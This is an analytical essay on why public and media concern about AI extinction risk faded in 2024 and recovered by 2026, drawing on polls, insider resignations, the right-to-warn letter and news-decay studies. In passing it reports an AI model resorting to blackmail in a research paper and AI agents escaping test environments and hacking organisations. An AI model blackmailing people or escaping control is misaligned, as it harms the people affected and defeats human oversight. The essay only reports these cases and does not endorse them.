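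The timing of the recovery doesn't fit the claim either. Concern about extinction had already risen by June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September and the Future of Life Institute issued its call to prohibit superintelligence in October. Over 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The book and the call may have helped keep concern high, but neither can have started the rise.

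The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces an interview with Soares by saying that people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world", but that Soares "didn't move on".

### Outreach since 2024

MIRI's communications team concluded that it had been too careful. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would probably make the opposite mistake, and intended to, by speaking up in time even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording. ControlAI criticised the field as a whole. It said that when it began, virtually nobody was taking the extinction risk from superintelligence directly to lawmakers. By March 2026, with fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 lawmakers, and more than 110 British lawmakers supported its campaign.

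The AI Policy Institute still polls on politically comfortable questions, but it now also asks some blunter ones. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. MIRI had asked governments and companies for an "off-switch" in 2024, meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

The biggest change is in who delivers the message. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety. ControlAI pays established video makers. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The video maker Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that his film about an AI model resorting to blackmail had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder",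 a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

Speaking plainly about AI risk has also given opponents something new to criticise. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One attack is little evidence of how millions of people respond to a warning, but the diplomatic groups had wanted to avoid this sort of association.

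The people now making the public case do not always believe it. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Green said he takes the different views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

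## Why the 2024 OpenAI departures and the right-to-warn letter changed little

A lack of credible warnings does not seem to be the only reason attention to AI risk faded in 2024. Between May and September, people who had worked on safety at OpenAI resigned, published an open letter, complained to a regulator and testified to the Senate. They got plenty of coverage, but much of it was about other things, and YouGov's measure of concern about extinction barely moved between March and December.

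### Two weeks in May

OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May that Ilya Sutskever was leaving. Altman told staff that Sutskever was "one of the greatest minds of our generation" and a dear friend. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" the company would make AGI safe and good for people (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), but he did not explain what had worried him during the board crisis.

Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, was much blunter. In a thread on X on 17 May, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until they "reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control superhuman AI, it promised 20% of its computing resources to the effort, but Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute".

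The same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research. A forum post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, named co-founder John Schulman as the likely new head of the team's work. Schulman had left by late August, and Fortune (2024) listed him with seven others who had left.

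Also on 17 May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were likely worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised the next day and said he hadn't known. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents setting out such terms carried his signature and those of other executives.

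On 20 May, the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice "eerily similar" to hers after she had turned down Altman's offer to record one. Altman replied that another actor had supplied the voice and that OpenAI had never meant it to resemble Johansson's, but the company withdrew it.

### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

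The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models and have little obligation to tell anyone. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were perfectly legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

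1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away money they had earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as the employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

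The right-to-warn signatories mentioned extinction, after inequality and misinformation, but they did not ask companies to slow down, run a particular test or withhold any model. A company could have granted all four of their requests without changing the systems it was building. Starting with the right to speak made some sense, because people need permission before they can give details, but it left readers who did not work at AI companies with nothing to do in response.

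Even sympathetic readers found the letter unsatisfying. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton wrote that he was drawn to people who warn about problems in advance, and that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see. But he called the letter opaque and complained that its signatories said little about what safe development would look like. The one specific charge he found in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

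Newton accepted that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin. He also thought the whole safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" in a year when the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". He got more out of a 165-page paper, published the same day by former Superalignment team member Leopold Aschenbrenner, that laid out a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence.

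### From the securities regulator to the Senate

In July the dispute moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. A lawyers' letter asked the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers' main legal argument was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Involving the SEC was clever because the agency had real powers, but those powers did not cover the risk of an AI system escaping control.

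Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned for whistleblowers for years, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's staff had rushed safety tests designed to prevent catastrophic harm so that the company could launch its GPT-4o model on time. Yet he did not ask what the tests had found, and his three questions were about the wording of the agreements, employees' requests to talk to federal authorities, and any SEC investigations.

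The insiders had their best platform on 17 September, when Senators Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing for them. Blumenthal's office announced that the hearing would explore ways "to protect consumers from the harms of AI". Helen Toner told the senators that many people inside the leading companies believed that building AI as smart as humans could lead to "literal human extinction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She added in writing that people in policy circles tended to treat such talk as science fiction or marketing (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

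William Saunders, who signed the right-to-warn letter after leaving OpenAI, thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years. He said OpenAI's new o1 model had done better than he had at an international computer science competition he spent years training for as a teenager. He warned that AI might conduct cyberattacks by itself or help to create new biological weapons. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he described how the Superalignment team had to work out its methods as it went along, "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible".

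But the hearing also covered many other topics. Blumenthal opened with foreign election interference, explicit fakes of Taylor Swift and of schoolchildren, and voice-cloning fraud before he turned to AGI. Of the other two witnesses, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, talked mostly about deepfakes and companies cutting their safety staff, and Margaret Mitchell talked about better documentation and research on training data. Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had told the Senate the truth about OpenAI's safety work. She replied that his description could be accurate, and that the real question was how much work was enough and who decided.

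Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's boldest predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were not. Her answer was a fair summary of what anyone knew, but it was unlikely to make headlines.

### A contract, a film star and a safety team

The coverage in May shows how easily OpenAI's other troubles drew attention away from the warning. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) reported the safety resignations below the scandal. Fortune (2024) grouped Johansson's accusation, the exit agreements and the Superalignment team's missing computing power in a "laundry list of PR problems". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) mentioned the long-term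 risks of AI only in its last paragraph.

Goldman and Kahn, however, led with Leike's complaint about safety, and VentureBeat put human extinction in its headline about the right-to-warn letter. Nobody seems to have counted all the stories, so these examples can't show what share ignored extinction.

An editor had understandable reasons to prefer the stories about Scarlett Johansson and the exit agreements to Leike's warning. Johansson was famous, and readers could listen to the ChatGPT voice and judge for themselves whether it sounded like hers. The exit agreements were signed documents that reporters could cite. Leike had no comparable evidence, because the harm he feared from neglecting safety would come from models that nobody had built yet.

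Prejudice against AI safety left over from the board crisis may also have contributed. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* argued that people had wrongly blamed AI safety for Altman's firing and had disparaged it ever since. A safety researcher's resignation could then look like the losing side leaving, which is roughly how Axios had interpreted Sutskever's.

### What the insiders won

OpenAI did change its exit agreements quickly. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped non-disparagement clauses for future leavers and released most of those who had already signed them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. This largely met the first of the letter's four requests 12 days before the letter came out, so the credit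 belongs to Vox and the employees who objected.

OpenAI also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns and a new Safety and Security Committee to replace some of the safety oversight it had lost. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman would lead the committee weeks after he dismantled a team with the same task.

Legislators were slower to act. California did not protect AI employees who report dangers until it passed SB 53 in September 2025. Whistleblower Network News has been urging readers to petition Congress to pass an AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

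The insiders were most successful when they asked OpenAI to fix a specific, embarrassing problem and the fix required little of the company. A promise not to take back employees' equity is easy to write and check, but nobody had an equally simple remedy for the dangers of AI.

### Jacob Coxon

Two years later, an insider's warning did get enormous attention. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, compared the reach of his post with that of earlier resignations, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a later count.

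| Who resigned | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days; 169 million by 13 September |

By the later count, Coxon got about 28 times as many views as Leike, but views don't measure how many people saw a post or agreed with it. Lichtenberg wrongly converts the views into "over 100 million accounts", since one account can view a post repeatedly. X can change how widely it shows posts, which makes counts from different years hard to compare. People also view posts because they find them ridiculous, or because everybody else is arguing about them.

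The gap is too large to dismiss, though, and far larger than any change in concern. YouGov found 39% of Americans concerned about extinction in March 2024 and 45% in spring 2026. Coxon's post can't have spread mainly because many more people were already afraid.

Leike's post differed from Coxon's more than Lichtenberg suggests in calling the two "nearly identical". Leike accused one company of neglecting safety in favour of products and urged its staff to do better, while Coxon accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives. People who don't care how OpenAI allocates its computing power might still care about Coxon's accusation.

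### Why Coxon's warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger at data centres. In May 2024 organised opposition to them barely existed. In February and March 2026 opposition became the majority view, and by September 77% of Americans in one poll worried about higher electricity rates. Two governors who had welcomed the industry, a Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict new projects. People who already resented AI companies over their power bills may have been readier to believe those companies were reckless in other ways.

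This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit Sharma's case well. He warned that "the world is in peril" just as opinion on data centres was turning, and got fewer views than Leike. The 2023 surge doesn't fit either, because Hinton and the pause letter made headlines around the world before data centres were a political issue.

The second difference was that Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Stanciuc published this before 1 a.m. in California, hours after Coxon's post, so Hubinger's support came early enough to have helped the post spread. Even Dario Amodei,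 who runs Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he planned to keep building.

OpenAI's leaders did not back Leike's complaint. Sutskever had just declared his confidence in the company, and six months earlier, most of its staff had threatened to quit in support of Altman. A reader in 2024 could reasonably treat the complaint as one side of an office dispute. Coxon's complaint was much harder to treat that way because the people he accused said he was mostly right.

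Politicians of both parties responded too. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, whose dismissive remarks about AI had tested badly with voters in 2024, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. But the post was already spreading fast by then, so they were probably reacting to the attention as much as causing it. The insiders of 2024 also had support from both parties, but the senators who backed them, Grassley, Hawley and Blumenthal, mostly asked about contracts, consumers and Altman's honesty.

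Lichtenberg's last explanation is luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads them to repeat it to others. Small accidents early on, such as which large account shares a post first, can decide whether this process starts. It works equally well for true and false claims, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was right. We can't measure how much was luck from only one success on this scale, but the large difference in reach between Sharma's post and Coxon's, seven months apart, suggests that much of it was.

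### What was missing in 2024

The 2024 insiders' demands were procedural, which probably limited interest in the right-to-warn letter but can't explain much else. The 2023 extinction statement was widely reported even though it contained no demand, and Leike's thread, which was not about procedure, reached far fewer people than Coxon's.

The departing employees and the letter's signatories also had no incident to point to. The visible harms in mid-2024 were fake pictures and bad search answers, and many people would soon conclude that AI had stalled. By the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, so readers no longer had to imagine the first step. The warnings of spring 2023 had drawn attention without an incident, but they were new then, as was the experience of talking to a computer that seemed to understand. A year later, people had already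 heard the warnings, and insiders had nothing new to show them.

The warnings of 2024 suffered because the insiders who might have confirmed Leike's account had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI, still worked there, or, like Sutskever, praised it. Disagreement among experts is a weaker explanation, because experts had disagreed just as openly in 2023. Toner told the Senate in writing that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that no neutral method exists to decide between them. A legislator could take that as a reason to wait, although she meant it as a reason not to.

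Finally, most people in 2024 had little personal reason to be angry with AI companies. If Lichtenberg is right about data centres, that changed two years later for reasons unrelated to extinction. But neither anger nor an incident was enough by itself. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had far more signatures than the right-to-warn letter, and the public was much angrier by then, but Lichtenberg still counts it among the warnings that made less of an impression than Coxon's seven posts.

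## Where the explanations disagree, and what the evidence says

Luck may decide which warning about AI spreads, but few news stories hold people's attention for long. People would probably have read less about existential risk in 2024 than in spring 2023 even without a board crisis, a lobbying campaign or an election. The other explanations therefore have less of the decline to account for, and not all of them fit the dates, the British surveys or the recovery of concern in 2025.

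### How quickly news fades by itself

Google searches about the biggest American news events of 2018 stayed above normal for a median of seven days, according to an Axios analysis quoted in Vuelio's *How long does a news story last?* Axios' *The insane news cycles of 2019* (2019) reported that surges of interest also lasted about a week that year.

Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, measured the decline day by day. They counted views of English Wikipedia articles about nearly 9,000 events: earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and, mostly, the deaths of well-known people. They modelled the views t days after the peak as

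S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

The part with β represents readers with a passing interest, and the part with α represents readers with a lasting one. In all five categories β was about 0.4, so the passing readership halves every 1.7 days (ln 2 divided by 0.4). The lasting readership, with α typically around 0.3, shrinks much more slowly and becomes the larger group after 10 or 11 days.

Suppose passing readers account for 1,000 views of an article on its peak day. They would account for about 61 views a day a week later, and about 18 after ten days. If lasting readers also account for 18 views on the tenth day, they would still account for 13 views a day after a month and 7 after 300 days. YouGov's March 2024 poll took place a little under 300 days after the extinction statement.

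Attention to a bigger event does not seem to fade more slowly at first. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016), a study of Wikipedia articles about plane crashes, found no significant correlation between the number of deaths and the speed of the early decline in attention. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), a study of a million users of the news-sharing site Digg, found that attention fades on a natural time scale as stories lose their novelty and compete with others.

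By these estimates, interest in the pause letter should have almost vanished before Hinton left Google a month later. Attention lasted through the spring because Hinton's departure and the extinction statement each brought a new audience, as the Bletchley summit did in the autumn. Fading interest in any one of these events needs no special explanation. It is harder to explain why the Seoul summit and the right-to-warn letter did not bring back an audience of the same size. Repetition is part of the reason, because a second open letter is less surprising than the first.

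Some subjects do hold attention. Searches about the Mexican border and the coming presidential election were steadier in 2019, according to Axios. Those subjects constantly produced news, and many people had a personal or political stake in them. Most Americans did not yet feel they had a personal stake in AI. In YouGov's December 2024 poll, 72% were not concerned about losing their job or working hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

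AI also competed with a lot of other news for attention in 2024, but most of the fall in concern came before the events that caused the largest spikes in searches. Among the news events in Axios' *2024's chaotic news cycles in one chart* (2024), the Paris Olympics caused the largest spike, followed by the election and the attempt on Trump's life in Pennsylvania, then the April eclipse and Mike Tyson's return to boxing.

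The Wikipedia studies are about sudden events, so their exact rates may not apply to an argument about the future. They also measure attention, not concern. Americans' concern about extinction fell by about a fifth in 20 months, while a Wikipedia article's page views from passing readers fall by more than that in a day. The natural decay of news can explain most of the lost attention, but it explains the lost concern only if people worry less about dangers they have not read about lately. YouGov's 2023 test, in which naming a danger raised people's worry, suggests some people do.

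### Which causes came early enough

Searches for existential risk had fallen back towards their usual level by late 2023. YouGov's measure of concern fell ten points in total, about seven of them by 18 March 2024. Later events could not have started the fall, though they could have kept concern low.

The Seoul summit, Google's advice about glue, the Goldman Sachs report, the Republican platform, the veto of SB 1047 and the reports of a slowdown all came after the March poll, so none of them can have started the decline. Andreessen's essays, the companies' promises to the White House, Biden's executive order and the OpenAI board crisis came before it, and people had been getting used to chatbots since the end of 2022. The deepfake scare began only about two months before the poll and after searches had dropped, so it could at most have added to a decline already under way.

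The board crisis could account for only part of the fall. YouGov (2023) found 43% of Americans concerned on 20 November, the day of the OpenAI staff letter, when few people can have formed a view of the directors. Taken at face value, this means that three points of the seven-point fall had already happened, leaving four to be explained by the crisis and everything else that happened that winter.

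The share of people who were very concerned fits the crisis explanation a little better. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% on the day of the staff letter and 15% the following March, so three of the four points were lost after the letter. But a three-point difference between polls of this size could easily be chance. Even if the drop was real, Biden's order came only three weeks before the crisis, too close for the polls to separate their effects.

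Concern fell by at most three points between March and December 2024. If several new causes had been pushing it down that year, it should have fallen further. Later causes might still have mattered by preventing a recovery. The resignations at OpenAI and the release of o1 gave people new reasons to worry, and no poll can rule out that concern would have risen without the campaign or the jokes about pizza.

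Politicians stayed interested in AI risk longer than voters did, at least until California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Party politics could therefore still explain why politicians stopped talking about it, even though the timing counts against party politics as the reason voters stopped worrying.

### What happened in Britain

British voters had no part in the American campaign and little reason to care who ran OpenAI. If those two things caused most of the decline, concern should have held up better in Britain than in the United States, but it should have fallen in both countries if people everywhere were calming down as they got used to chatbots.

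The British survey closest to YouGov's American series asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023 (YouGov, 2023). No other cause gained between February 2022 and mid-2023. When YouGov asked again in January 2025, two-thirds of Britons chose nuclear war, up from just over half. Shawcroft, a vice-chair of London's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports this result in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* but does not give the figure for AI. Because people could choose three causes, the increase for nuclear war does not mean that fewer people chose AI.

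In the week of the Bletchley summit, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, compared with 17% in May. Answers to the rest of the survey had also stayed the same, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. So British opinion had not softened by the start of November, though the summit had put the subject back on front pages that week, which may have hidden a decline.

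Fear of extinction from AI was not very widespread in Britain even in 2023. In Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), a survey of 5,098 people that November, 19% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought it unlikely.

The British evidence for 2024 is about AI in general. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) found that British adults were around a fifth more likely than a year earlier to choose negative emotions to describe their feelings about AI. Over the same year, the share who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 19% to 43%. The share who thought AI could match human intelligence by the end of the 2030s hardly changed, going from 49% in 2023 to 47% in 2024.

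*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, shows a similar pattern. DSIT asked people for one word that represented how they felt about AI. The answers changed little between August 2023 and the summer of 2024, and "scary" was still the most common. But mentions of "robot" fell from 228 in 2022 to 151 in 2023 and 103 in 2024. DSIT suggests that people were moving from sensational ideas of AI to realistic ones as they used chatbots. NatCen, a research organisation, found that concern about five of six uses of AI rose between 2022/23 and 2024/25. The sharpest rise, from 44% to 59%, was for AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare.

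Britons were therefore using AI much more, thinking of it less as a robot, and worrying about it at least as much as before. Familiarity may have changed what they feared, but it doesn't seem to have made them less worried.

The British surveys also fit poorly with the view that government action reassured people. After the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". Britain then hosted the first summit and set up a safety institute. But a separate survey that YouGov cites found that 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

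In the United States, Gallup found fewer people in 2024 who thought AI did more harm than good. The contrast with Britain is only weak evidence of an American cause, because the questions differ and Pew's measure of Americans' worry was as steady as the British measures. There is even less evidence from other countries. *Setting the AI Agenda*, for instance, shows that Swedish opinion writers took up long-term risks in 2023, but not whether they later dropped them.

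### Voters, editors and politicians

Several of the explanations conflict only if they are meant to explain the same people's behaviour. Lobbying could explain what legislators did, and summit agendas could explain what diplomats did. Hardly any voters lobby legislators or read summit agendas, but millions of them tried a chatbot, which could explain why public attention changed.

Searches fell first, then public concern, then political activity, so politicians probably did not lead the public to stop worrying. They may instead have noticed that voters were not asking about extinction and turned to other issues. Political activity may also have fallen last simply because bills take months to pass and summits take longer to plan.

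The best case for the deepfake explanation is that editors who tired of extinction could keep writing about AI's dangers by covering fraud or fake videos. Danger was a common theme before anyone published an open letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found language associated with danger in 37.7% of AI articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8% afterwards.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* describes a further reason for politicians to drop the subject. After the panic settled, AI executives began saying that Chinese AI was a greater security threat than AI that escapes control. That argument gives legislators a reason to speed American companies up instead of slowing them down to prevent rogue AI. This version of the industry explanation doesn't depend on heavy lobbying or a split between the parties. It is consistent with Trump and Harris both describing AI as a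 race with China during the campaign, and with Macron's worries about falling behind the United States.

### What people remembered later

Writers looking back in 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting accounts. Wong suggested in The Atlantic in August 2025 that the shock of ChatGPT had worn off and chatbots had kept making silly mistakes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled in March 2026 that people had simply moved on. Weiss-Blatt wrote in a review for Techdirt, much closer to the events, that "AI panic" had flooded 2024 and caused a backlash, so she and Wong disagree about whether the year was quiet.

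Gary Marcus, the scientist who had long predicted that AI progress would plateau, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the biggest consequence of the warnings was to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. He also argues that the warnings drowned out calmer forecasts. He says he shares the doomers' wish to prepare for the future, so he is not dismissing the danger.

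These are recollections by people with strong views, and none of them gives a measurement of why attention fell. They also show how people misremember the order of events. Google gave the glue-on-pizza advice that Wong cites two months after most of the fall in American concern, though the example is vivid and easy to connect with the loss of fear. His other suggestion, that the novelty had worn off, fits the dates much better. The accounts are more useful as evidence of how journalists and campaigners felt, since they were among those who stopped talking about extinction or struggled to get others to listen.

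### What the recovery rules out

By June 2025, 43% of Americans were again concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 37% in March. That rise is about two standard errors, so on the June poll alone it might have been due to chance, but the 45% recorded in spring 2026 makes this unlikely.

Trump was in office during the recovery, and his administration was openly hostile to AI safety. By August 2025, his adviser David Sacks was calling people who wanted AI regulation or feared widespread job losses a "doomer cult", according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. AI companies were richer and more influential than in 2023, the Paris summit had sidelined safety, and more people than ever used chatbots. If any of these had been holding public concern down, concern should not have recovered while they persisted.

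The party explanation could still be right if the recovery came mainly from Democrats alarmed by Trump. Democrats' expectations about AI's effects on society had already worsened by March 2025. But partisan divisions were not rigid, even among political leaders. Vance, who had complained about hand-wringing over safety in February, later said he had read the "AI 2027" scenario.

The recovery also gives little support to the view that government action had reassured people, since concern did not rise in the weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order.

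The disappointments of 2025 also test the view that people stopped worrying because AI looked overhyped. In December 2025, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described how talk of an AI bubble and the letdown of GPT-5 had put people warning about AI risk on the defensive again, much as in late 2024. Yet public concern was at 45% in spring 2026, slightly higher than before GPT-5 came out. It could have dipped and recovered between those two polls, but public fear does not seem to follow the industry's fortunes closely.

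The recovery fits explanations whose causes wear off or depend on fresh news. Interest that decays by itself can revive when something new happens, and the reputational damage from the board crisis could fade with time. Even *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from lost jobs and the concentration of power, described a "dramatic resurgence" of existential-risk claims that year.

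| Explanation | Timing | Main audience | Best evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News fades by itself | Early enough | Public, news | Interest in big stories usually lasts about a week | Explains lost attention better than lost concern |
| The OpenAI board crisis | Early enough for part of the fall | Technology industry, policy circles | Concern fell during the following winter | Few voters knew who the directors were |
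| Industry money and arguments | Essays early, most political spending late | Politicians, technology industry | Newsom echoed investors' worries in his veto of SB 1047 | Legislators passed the bill, and concern returned as the industry grew richer |
| The US presidential campaign | Too late for the public | Politicians | Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order | Voters of the two parties moved closer together |
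| People got used to AI | Early enough | Public, news | Fewer Britons associated AI with robots | British worry did not fall, and American concern returned |
| AI looked limited and overhyped | Too late for most of the fall | Investors, news | Americans' pessimism about AI's effects fell during 2024 | Fear of extinction hardly moved in the same months |
| The warnings went too far | Early enough | Politicians, technology industry | Meta released a model that campaigners' proposals would have banned, and no disaster followed | The best-known warnings did not predict disaster by 2024 |
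| New laws and orders | Early enough | Politicians, news | The main measures coincided with the fall | Most Americans feared too little regulation |
| The change of subject at the summits | Too late for the public | Officials, diplomats | Loss of control was not on the Paris agenda | Concern had fallen before the Seoul agenda widened |
| Deepfakes and election fears | Too late to start the fall | News, politicians | A growing share of news stories mentioned AI and elections | Nobody has shown that they replaced stories about extinction |
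| Safety organisations changed their message | Mostly too late | News, politicians | MIRI published little in 2024 | Journalists were also asking MIRI for fewer interviews |
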